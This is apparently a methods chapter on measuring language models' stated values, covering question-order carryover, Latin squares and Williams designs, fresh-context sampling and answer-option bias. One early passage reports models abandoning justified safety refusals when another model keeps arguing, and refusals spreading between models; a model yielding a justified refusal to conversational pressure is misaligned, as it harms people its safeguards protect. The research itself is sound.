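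In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens answers a survey, discusses the issue with the help of balanced information, and then answers the survey again. The organizers treat the later answers as better informed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses results from such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots change people's views. A quarter of its participants talk to the chatbot about travel instead of policy, to measure how much opinions shift without relevant discussion.

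The case against such shifts in a model's views is strongest when they come from reading. Someone who asks for a summary of a conservative classic hasn't asked the assistant to become more conservative about gun control, and may not notice that it has. A careful reader would also allow for a book presenting only one side. And if a model really learned from two opposing books, it should end up with about the same views whichever it read first. Geng and colleagues didn't test the effect of reading order, but Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 study in which larger models gave more weight to evidence that came later.

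A developer may want a model to reconsider a moral dilemma, but not to abandon a justified refusal of a safety query because another model kept arguing. The shift rate doesn't distinguish abandoning a justified refusal from becoming more cautious, which also occurred. The researchers report that Claude's frequent refusals tended to convince other models that a request was harmful.

The persuasion results could reflect either a response to evidence or drift under conversational pressure. Facts changed more of GPT-5's answers than any other technique, as expected if the model was responding to evidence. But endorsements by respected people changed 64.4% of answers, only 8 percentage points fewer, and the paper doesn't report checking whether the facts were true. *BeliefShift* (2026) includes tests designed to distinguish between these two explanations.

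### Drift over ten turns

Answers can also change when nobody argues for a position. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three models advise a simulated user on ten decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for more independent work. Half the decisions set self-direction against security, and half set universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, against power. In the baseline condition, neither the model nor the simulated user was told to favour either value.

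The researchers used a *probe* rather than asking the models what they valued. A probe is a simple formula that estimates, from a model's internal activity, which values a text expresses. They trained it on passages labelled with the ten values from the questionnaire that followed the chess conversations. After each of ten replies, they subtracted the score for one value from the score for its opposite, so a positive drift in the table means movement towards universalism or self-direction.

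| Model | Universalism or power: drift over ten turns | Average change per turn | Self-direction or security: drift over ten turns | Average change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.97 | 1.05 | −0.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.51 | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.01 | 0.59 | +0.50 | 0.51 |

The scores are in standard deviations of the probe's training data. They drifted, but not in a common direction, and one model hardly moved on universalism and power. The average change from one reply to the next, in either direction, was about as large as the net drift over the whole conversation. The drift is averaged over 25 conversations, so it isn't just one reply's fluctuation, but a single reply is a poor guide to a model's usual position.

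Much of Qwen's shift on self-direction came from a strong first reply followed by milder ones. The first user message was always the same, but later ones depended on the conversation. For example, a user who starts to worry about paying rent gives the assistant a good reason to write more about security. The probe may also have measured the subject of the reply more than the side it took, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human judgments. So this drift is a change in the values expressed in a conversation, and it may or may not accompany a change in stated preferences.

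In other conditions, the researchers told the assistant, the user or both to promote a value. When a system instruction told Qwen to promote self-direction and the user pushed for security, the model's score was 2.10 after the first reply, then fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 after the second and stayed there. But in 39 of the 48 combinations in which the assistant and user promoted opposing values, the value the model had favoured without instructions still came out ahead on average, whichever of the two was promoting it.

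## Randomized order, counterbalancing and fresh contexts

A model may change its answer because it has read a good argument, or because it has just answered "4" ten times in a row. Researchers who want to report what a model prefers must decide which earlier text, if any, should be allowed to affect its answers. They need to decide this before choosing a design, because the standard designs estimate different quantities.

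The simplest quantity is P(y | x, nothing before), the probability that the model gives answer y when someone opens a new chat and asks question x. Researchers may instead want the average over many orders of a questionnaire, which means averaging P(y | x, c) over the histories c that the other questions produce. This average suits studies that use a model in place of survey respondents, especially if the human survey also randomized its order. It depends on which other questions are included, so adding ten questions about crime could change it even if x stays the same.

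A study can also estimate how a model answers an item after a specified kind of conversation, such as an hour of algebra tutoring. The researcher then needs a sample of such conversations to put before the item, which no ordering of the questionnaire items can replace.

### What randomization does to carryover

Randomizing the order averages carryover but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model says yes to an item 60% of the time in a fresh context, 80% of the time after item A and 40% of the time after item B. If half the runs ask A first and half ask B first, the average is 60%, the same as in a fresh context. But every answer came from a conversation that had shifted the yes rate by 20 points, and the averages match only because the two shifts happen to cancel. If the yes rate after B were 70%, the average would be 75%, and more runs wouldn't correct it. Salecha and colleagues saw a shift like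 this persist in GPT-4, which described itself about as flatteringly after they shuffled all 100 items.

Randomization makes comparisons between items fairer. In a fixed order, each item always follows the same earlier items, so a difference between the answers to two items could come from what preceded them. Across random orders, every item follows much the same mix of earlier items.

Averages over random orders can still mislead. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three models accepted or rejected 30 research proposals. Each model judged the whole set 200 times, each time in a new random order and with all 30 proposals in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after rejecting one, but only 66.6% right after accepting one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same tendency to be less likely to make a decision if they had just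 made it, and Claude's decisions depended on each of its last three.

Li and Ding prove that, under their model of the judge, picking the proposal with the highest average acceptance rate still works, given enough runs and a clear enough gap between the best proposal and the rest. Comparing two groups of proposals is less safe. In their model, each proposal has a quality θ, the context adds a shift C, and the probability of acceptance is

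P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + C)).

Suppose an even group has two proposals of quality 0, and a mixed group has one of quality −2 and one of quality 2. Both groups have an average quality of 0 and, without any shift, an acceptance rate of 50%. If the context shifts every proposal by −1, the rate falls to 27% in the even group and 39% in the mixed group. The mixed group now looks better by 12 points, and more runs only make that estimate more precise. The same could happen when comparing yes rates for, say, environmental and economic statements.

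The 12 points correctly describe acceptance rates in that setting, but they are an error if the researcher wants to measure the proposals' quality. To estimate quality, Li and Ding fit the equation, with terms for the previous answers, the first position and the run. They checked the fitted equations on 100 new batches per model, and 34 of the 36 rates at which one answer followed another fell within the predicted 95% ranges. They warn that another task or judge may need a different equation.

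### Random orders and Latin squares

The simplest way to randomize is to shuffle the items before every run. The program then starts a new conversation, asks the items in the shuffled order, and saves that order with the answers. Over many runs, each item appears about equally often in every position and after each of the others.

In a small study, random ordering balances the items' positions only roughly. In 40 runs of four items, each item would come first 10 times on average, but it could easily come first 7 or 13 times. *Counterbalancing* uses a planned set of orders instead.

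The basic plan is a *Latin square*, a grid with as many rows and columns as there are items, in which each item occurs once in every row and once in every column. Each row gives the order for one run, and each column is a position in that order. For four items, the simplest square has the rows ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each item comes first, second, third and last once.

But this square does little to control carryover. A comes immediately before B in three of the four rows, and B never comes immediately before A. If A influences the next answer, it affects only B, because A comes last in the remaining row.

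### Williams designs

A *Williams design*, named after the statistician who published the method in 1949, also balances each item's immediate predecessor. The immediate predecessor is a sensible place to start, since Pew Research Center singles out the questions directly before an item as a source of context for it. For four items, the design has these rows:

| Run | Order | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
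| 1 | A B D C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B C A D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C D B A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D A C B | DA, AC, CB |

Each position still contains all four items. Four items can form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, and the last column lists each pair exactly once. For example, A comes right before B once and right after B once.

The square can be built for any even number of items, n, by numbering them around a circle. The first row is 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on, and each later row replaces every item with the next one around the circle. With four items, the first row is A B D C, where the steps from one item to the next are one, two and three places forward. Because the steps all differ, each item comes immediately before every other item exactly once across the rows.

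A Latin square picked at random usually won't have each item follow every other item equally often. Williams squares do, but according to *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016), they make up only 6 of the 24 possible Latin square designs for four treatments. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) says that an even number of items needs one Williams square and an odd number needs two, so a questionnaire with 40 items takes 40 orders and one with 41 items takes 82.

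If the study runs several squares, the program should randomly reassign the items to the letters for each square, as Li and Ding do. They find that when the items are close in quality, their version of the design can identify the best one more reliably than random shuffling, without extra model calls.

### What stays unbalanced

In the four-run design, A comes two places before B once and two places before D once, but never two places before C. If A's influence reaches two items ahead, it can affect B and D at that distance but not C. The design does balance whether an item has already come up. Run 3 is run 1 backwards and run 4 is run 2 backwards, so A comes before C in two runs and after it in the other two. The distances between A and C still differ from those between other pairs.

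Claude's decisions about the research proposals depended on its previous three decisions, so items before the most recent one can affect an answer. Williams also found larger designs that balance the influence of any number of preceding items, provided those influences are additive. These designs use m(m − 1) orders for m items, which is 12 orders for four items and 1,640 for 41. They exist when m is a prime number or a power of a prime. Since 40 is neither, a researcher with 40 items has to rely on random reassignment to even out the more distant influences.

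A Williams design balances the order of the questions but not the model's answers. If a model always says yes to question A, every question after A also follows a yes, and the data can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the reply. Separating the two requires a transcript with the other reply written in, as in Kang's audit.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a Williams design to test whether a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini changes a person's value priorities. Each of 200 American adults read three dilemmas and, after each one, wrote advice and answered a different part of a values questionnaire. With three dilemmas, the design needs two squares, which together contain all six possible orders. The researchers balanced the order of the questionnaire parts in the same way and shuffled the items within each part.

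Participants who talked to a model at the second dilemma then shifted towards personal over social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with a control group that read a fixed AI-written text. The shift had mostly disappeared by the third dilemma. In a pilot study, scores on some values differed by up to 0.37 points between parts of the questionnaire, so switching parts could have produced a change of similar size.

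Rahman and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They counterbalanced the parts, and they estimated

(change in the conversation group) − (change in the control group).

Any effect the sequence has equally on both groups cancels out of this difference. If the conversation made people more sensitive to the dilemma they had read before it, that effect would not cancel, because the control group had no conversation. Groups of 50 can't be divided evenly among six orders, so the analysis included terms for order, dilemma and questionnaire part.

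### Testing for order effects in randomized data

Data from random orders can also reveal whether position affected the answers. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, tested this in a survey of 11,793 Facebook users, with 53 questions about the company and its product in random order. Their test has four steps:

1. Keep only the completed surveys, about 30% of the total. People who give up early are missing from the later positions, so a difference between early and late answers might otherwise reflect who was left.
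2. For each question, fit a straight line that predicts the answer from its position. The line gives the expected difference between asking the question last and asking it first, in standard deviations.
3. Randomly reorder the positions and fit the line again. Any slope that remains is due to chance, because the reordering has broken the link between positions and answers. The researchers did this 200 times.
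4. Compare the real slope with the 200 chance slopes. If it lies well outside their range, position probably affected the answers.

Some questions had slopes that chance didn't explain, and the largest effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. With 53 tests, two or three would fall outside a 95% range by chance, so some caution is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for effects of each question on the answer to the next. About 10% of the possible pairs had an effect, usually under 0.2 standard deviations. But the pattern changed depending on whether the analysis used pairs that began at odd-numbered or even-numbered positions, so they don't claim to have found large, lasting effects. The data were thin for this purpose because 53 questions can form 2,756 ordered pairs, and one completed survey contains only 52 of them.

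A year later, the researchers gave a 33-question version to three groups of about 4,200 people each. One group answered in random order, one in an order chosen by an algorithm, and one in an order designed mainly by a survey expert. The other two orders each shifted some average answers relative to the random order, but by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. This result agreed with the estimate from the randomized survey.

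Researchers can use the same test on a language model with a few changes. Models don't drop out, but they do refuse items or give unusable answers, and the refusal rate may also change with position. A straight line can also miss an effect, because its slope may be close to zero if only the first answer differs from the rest or if an item changes only after one particular neighbour. A separate term for first place catches the first of these cases. In Li and Ding's data, Gemini accepted fewer proposals when they came first than when they came right after a rejection.

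The reshuffling should also keep the answers from each conversation together. Answers within a run influence one another, so the program should swap whole orders between runs instead of moving individual answers.

When the researcher adds items to a conversation one at a time, the first answer in every run comes from a fresh context. If the order is randomized, these first answers form a small fresh-context study that needs no extra runs. With 40 items, they make up one fortieth of all answers. This doesn't work if the model sees the whole questionnaire at the start, as the judges did with the 30 proposals.

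### One order, a thousand samples

Asking a model the same questionnaire in the same order a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its stated preferences, but only for that order.

Suppose the yes rate for an item averages 60% over all orders, and varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 15 points. With m orders and n samples of each, the standard error of the estimated average is

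√(0.15² / m + 0.2175 / mn),

where 0.2175 is the average variance of a yes-or-no answer within one order. A study with 1,000 answers could then have any of these standard errors:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 order, 1,000 samples | 15.1 points |
| 100 orders, 10 samples each | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 orders, 1 sample each | 1.5 points |

A researcher who used one order and treated the samples as independent would report an error of about 1.5 points, a tenth of the real one. Drawing the order at random doesn't help if every run then uses it, because, as Li and Ding point out, the average settles on a value that depends on which order was drawn. For the same reason, they calculate uncertainty by resampling whole batches of 30 answers rather than single answers, which accounts for the dependence between answers in the same batch.

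### Asking each item in a fresh context

The fresh-context design avoids question-order effects altogether. The procedure is simple, but each part of it matters:

1. Start a new conversation for every answer, with one item in it.
2. Turn off any memory feature, so that no notes from past chats enter the context.
3. Use the same system instructions, word for word, in every call.
4. Vary the order and labels of the answer options, and save which version the model saw.
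5. Record the exact model version, the date, the temperature and the full text sent. If the researcher runs the model locally, the record should include how many conversations the computer processed at once, since large batches distorted some of Kang's samples.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, sampled about two million answers independently in this way. They asked 21 versions of a small model 193 questions from the World Values Survey, and drew 500 answers to each question from each version at a temperature of 0.9. Ten of the versions were instructed to answer as a member of a demographic group, and another ten had extra training on text by such a group.

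Researchers who ask each question in a separate call can't study how one respondent's answers relate to each other. In a human survey, they could check whether the people who value family most also respect authority most, but here no simulated respondent has answered both questions. Williams and colleagues instead used the average answers of the ten groups to check whether groups that scored high on one question also scored high on another.

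The models matched the human pattern of links poorly, even when their answers to single questions were fairly close to people's. The versions with extra training matched the human answers best question by question, but their pattern of links correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the versions with instructions. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999.

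As an alternative, Williams and colleagues suggest having each simulated respondent answer the questions in turn, with its earlier answers in the context. This would connect the answers but also bring back carryover. A strong link between two items could then mean that the model has coherent opinions, or that it copied its last answer.

### What an empty history leaves in place

An empty conversation history is also an experimental condition, and a model's first reply isn't necessarily its most genuine. If a model tends to hedge when given a single statement about itself, asking each item alone will consistently produce hedged answers.

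A model may still recognize an item as part of a test even when it is asked alone. Repeating the same wording won't show whether this affected the answer, so the researcher has to reword the item and see whether the answer changes.

Nor does a fresh-context estimate, however precise, show how the model would answer after an hour of work with a user.

### What remained after shuffling the options

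The order and labels of the options still matter in a fresh context, and in an earlier generation of models they often mattered more than the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They asked each question separately and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter.

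With the options in their usual order, the models seemed to differ in how widely they spread their probability over the options, and some concentrated it on one. But each model's spread hardly depended on the question. In the census data, answers to a question about sex split almost evenly, while nearly everyone answered no when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. A given model spread its answers about as widely on both questions.

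The models' answers mostly reflected a preference for the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked each question with its options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the results. For base models of every size, which had no training as assistants, the average was close to an equal split between the options on every question.

When the order of the options is counterbalanced, a model that always answers A automatically splits its choices equally between them, just as it would land in the centre of the Political Compass Test. Averaging across the orders removed the bias towards A, and little other pattern remained in the base models' answers.

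The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but still didn't resemble the census. GPT-4's answers came closest, but they were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This affects studies of which social group a model represents, because a model whose answers are close to an equal split will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, for reasons unrelated to that group's opinions.

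In a further test on base models, the researchers shuffled labels and positions separately, so that option A could appear second. The preference for the label was generally stronger than the preference for the first position. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I instead, which fits the researchers' idea that models favour letters that often begin English sentences. With labels such as R, S and N, which are more similar in frequency, the label bias became somewhat less common but the position bias grew.

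They also had models fill in the whole questionnaire in sequence, with a summary of the earlier answers in the prompt. This did not make the answers realistic either. With or without shuffled options, a simple classifier could tell every model's questionnaires from real census records more than 90% of the time.

The results show why a study should report the answers for each option order separately, since two opposite patterns can average to 50%. They don't show that a current model's stated values would disappear after shuffling, because the models tested are several generations old and the questions asked about facts such as age and income, which a model doesn't have.

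### A design with three arms

A researcher who wants to know how much the history matters can combine the approaches in one experiment. For a questionnaire with 40 items, a Williams design needs 40 runs. The experiment then has three arms, each with 40 answers to every item:

| Arm | What comes before the item | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing | 1,600 |
| Randomized | The items that precede it in that run's order | 1,600 |
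| Neutral filler | The same number of unrelated exchanges | 1,600, plus 1,560 to create the filler |

The total is 6,360 calls. The filler is 40 conversations of 39 short exchanges each, on subjects such as cooking times or the rules of a card game. If an item comes tenth in run 7, the filler arm takes the seventh filler conversation, cuts it after nine exchanges and asks the item next. Each filler conversation can be used for all 40 items because the program never adds the answers to those items to it.

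The difference between the randomized and fresh arms is the total effect of the questionnaire's history. The difference between the filler and fresh arms is the effect of having had any conversation of that length. The difference between the randomized and filler arms is the effect specific to the questionnaire. If the filler contains no ratings, this difference includes copying of the answer scale. A fourth arm, with filler questions that use the same scale, would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

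None of the arms estimates how the model would answer after a tutoring session or a political debate. To estimate that, the researcher would replace the filler with a sample of those conversations, preferably several on each subject, so that the result doesn't depend on one transcript.

The researcher can also use the fresh arm to measure ordinary variation, by splitting its 40 answers to each item into two halves and comparing them. Geng and colleagues' study lacked this baseline.

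Forty answers per item are enough for an average over the questionnaire but not for firm conclusions about single items. If the yes rate is around 60%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 11 points for one item, so a shift of 15 points could easily be chance. Thirteen Williams squares would reduce the error to about 3 points but would take 82,680 calls. When the model's probabilities are available, researchers can read them directly in the fresh arm, which then needs far fewer calls, but the randomized arm still needs many different orders.

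A conversation takes more computation than the same number of calls in fresh contexts, because the model has to process the whole transcript at every turn. A 40-item conversation involves 820 items of input in total, compared with 40 in the fresh arm. Software that stores intermediate results can reduce the extra computation.

Every arm should use each direction of the answer scale in half its runs, assigned separately from the item order. Running every item order with both scale directions doubles the number of item calls.

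Before collecting data, the researcher should state which of the three quantities is the main one. The researcher should then report the answers to each item in each arm, the spread between orders, the effect of position, and the refusals. The number of different orders and the number of samples of each should be reported separately, since "1,000 responses" could mean many orders or many samples of one order. The researcher should also report the results for each labelling and the share of saturated items, since labels and saturation both complicated the results of Kang's audit.
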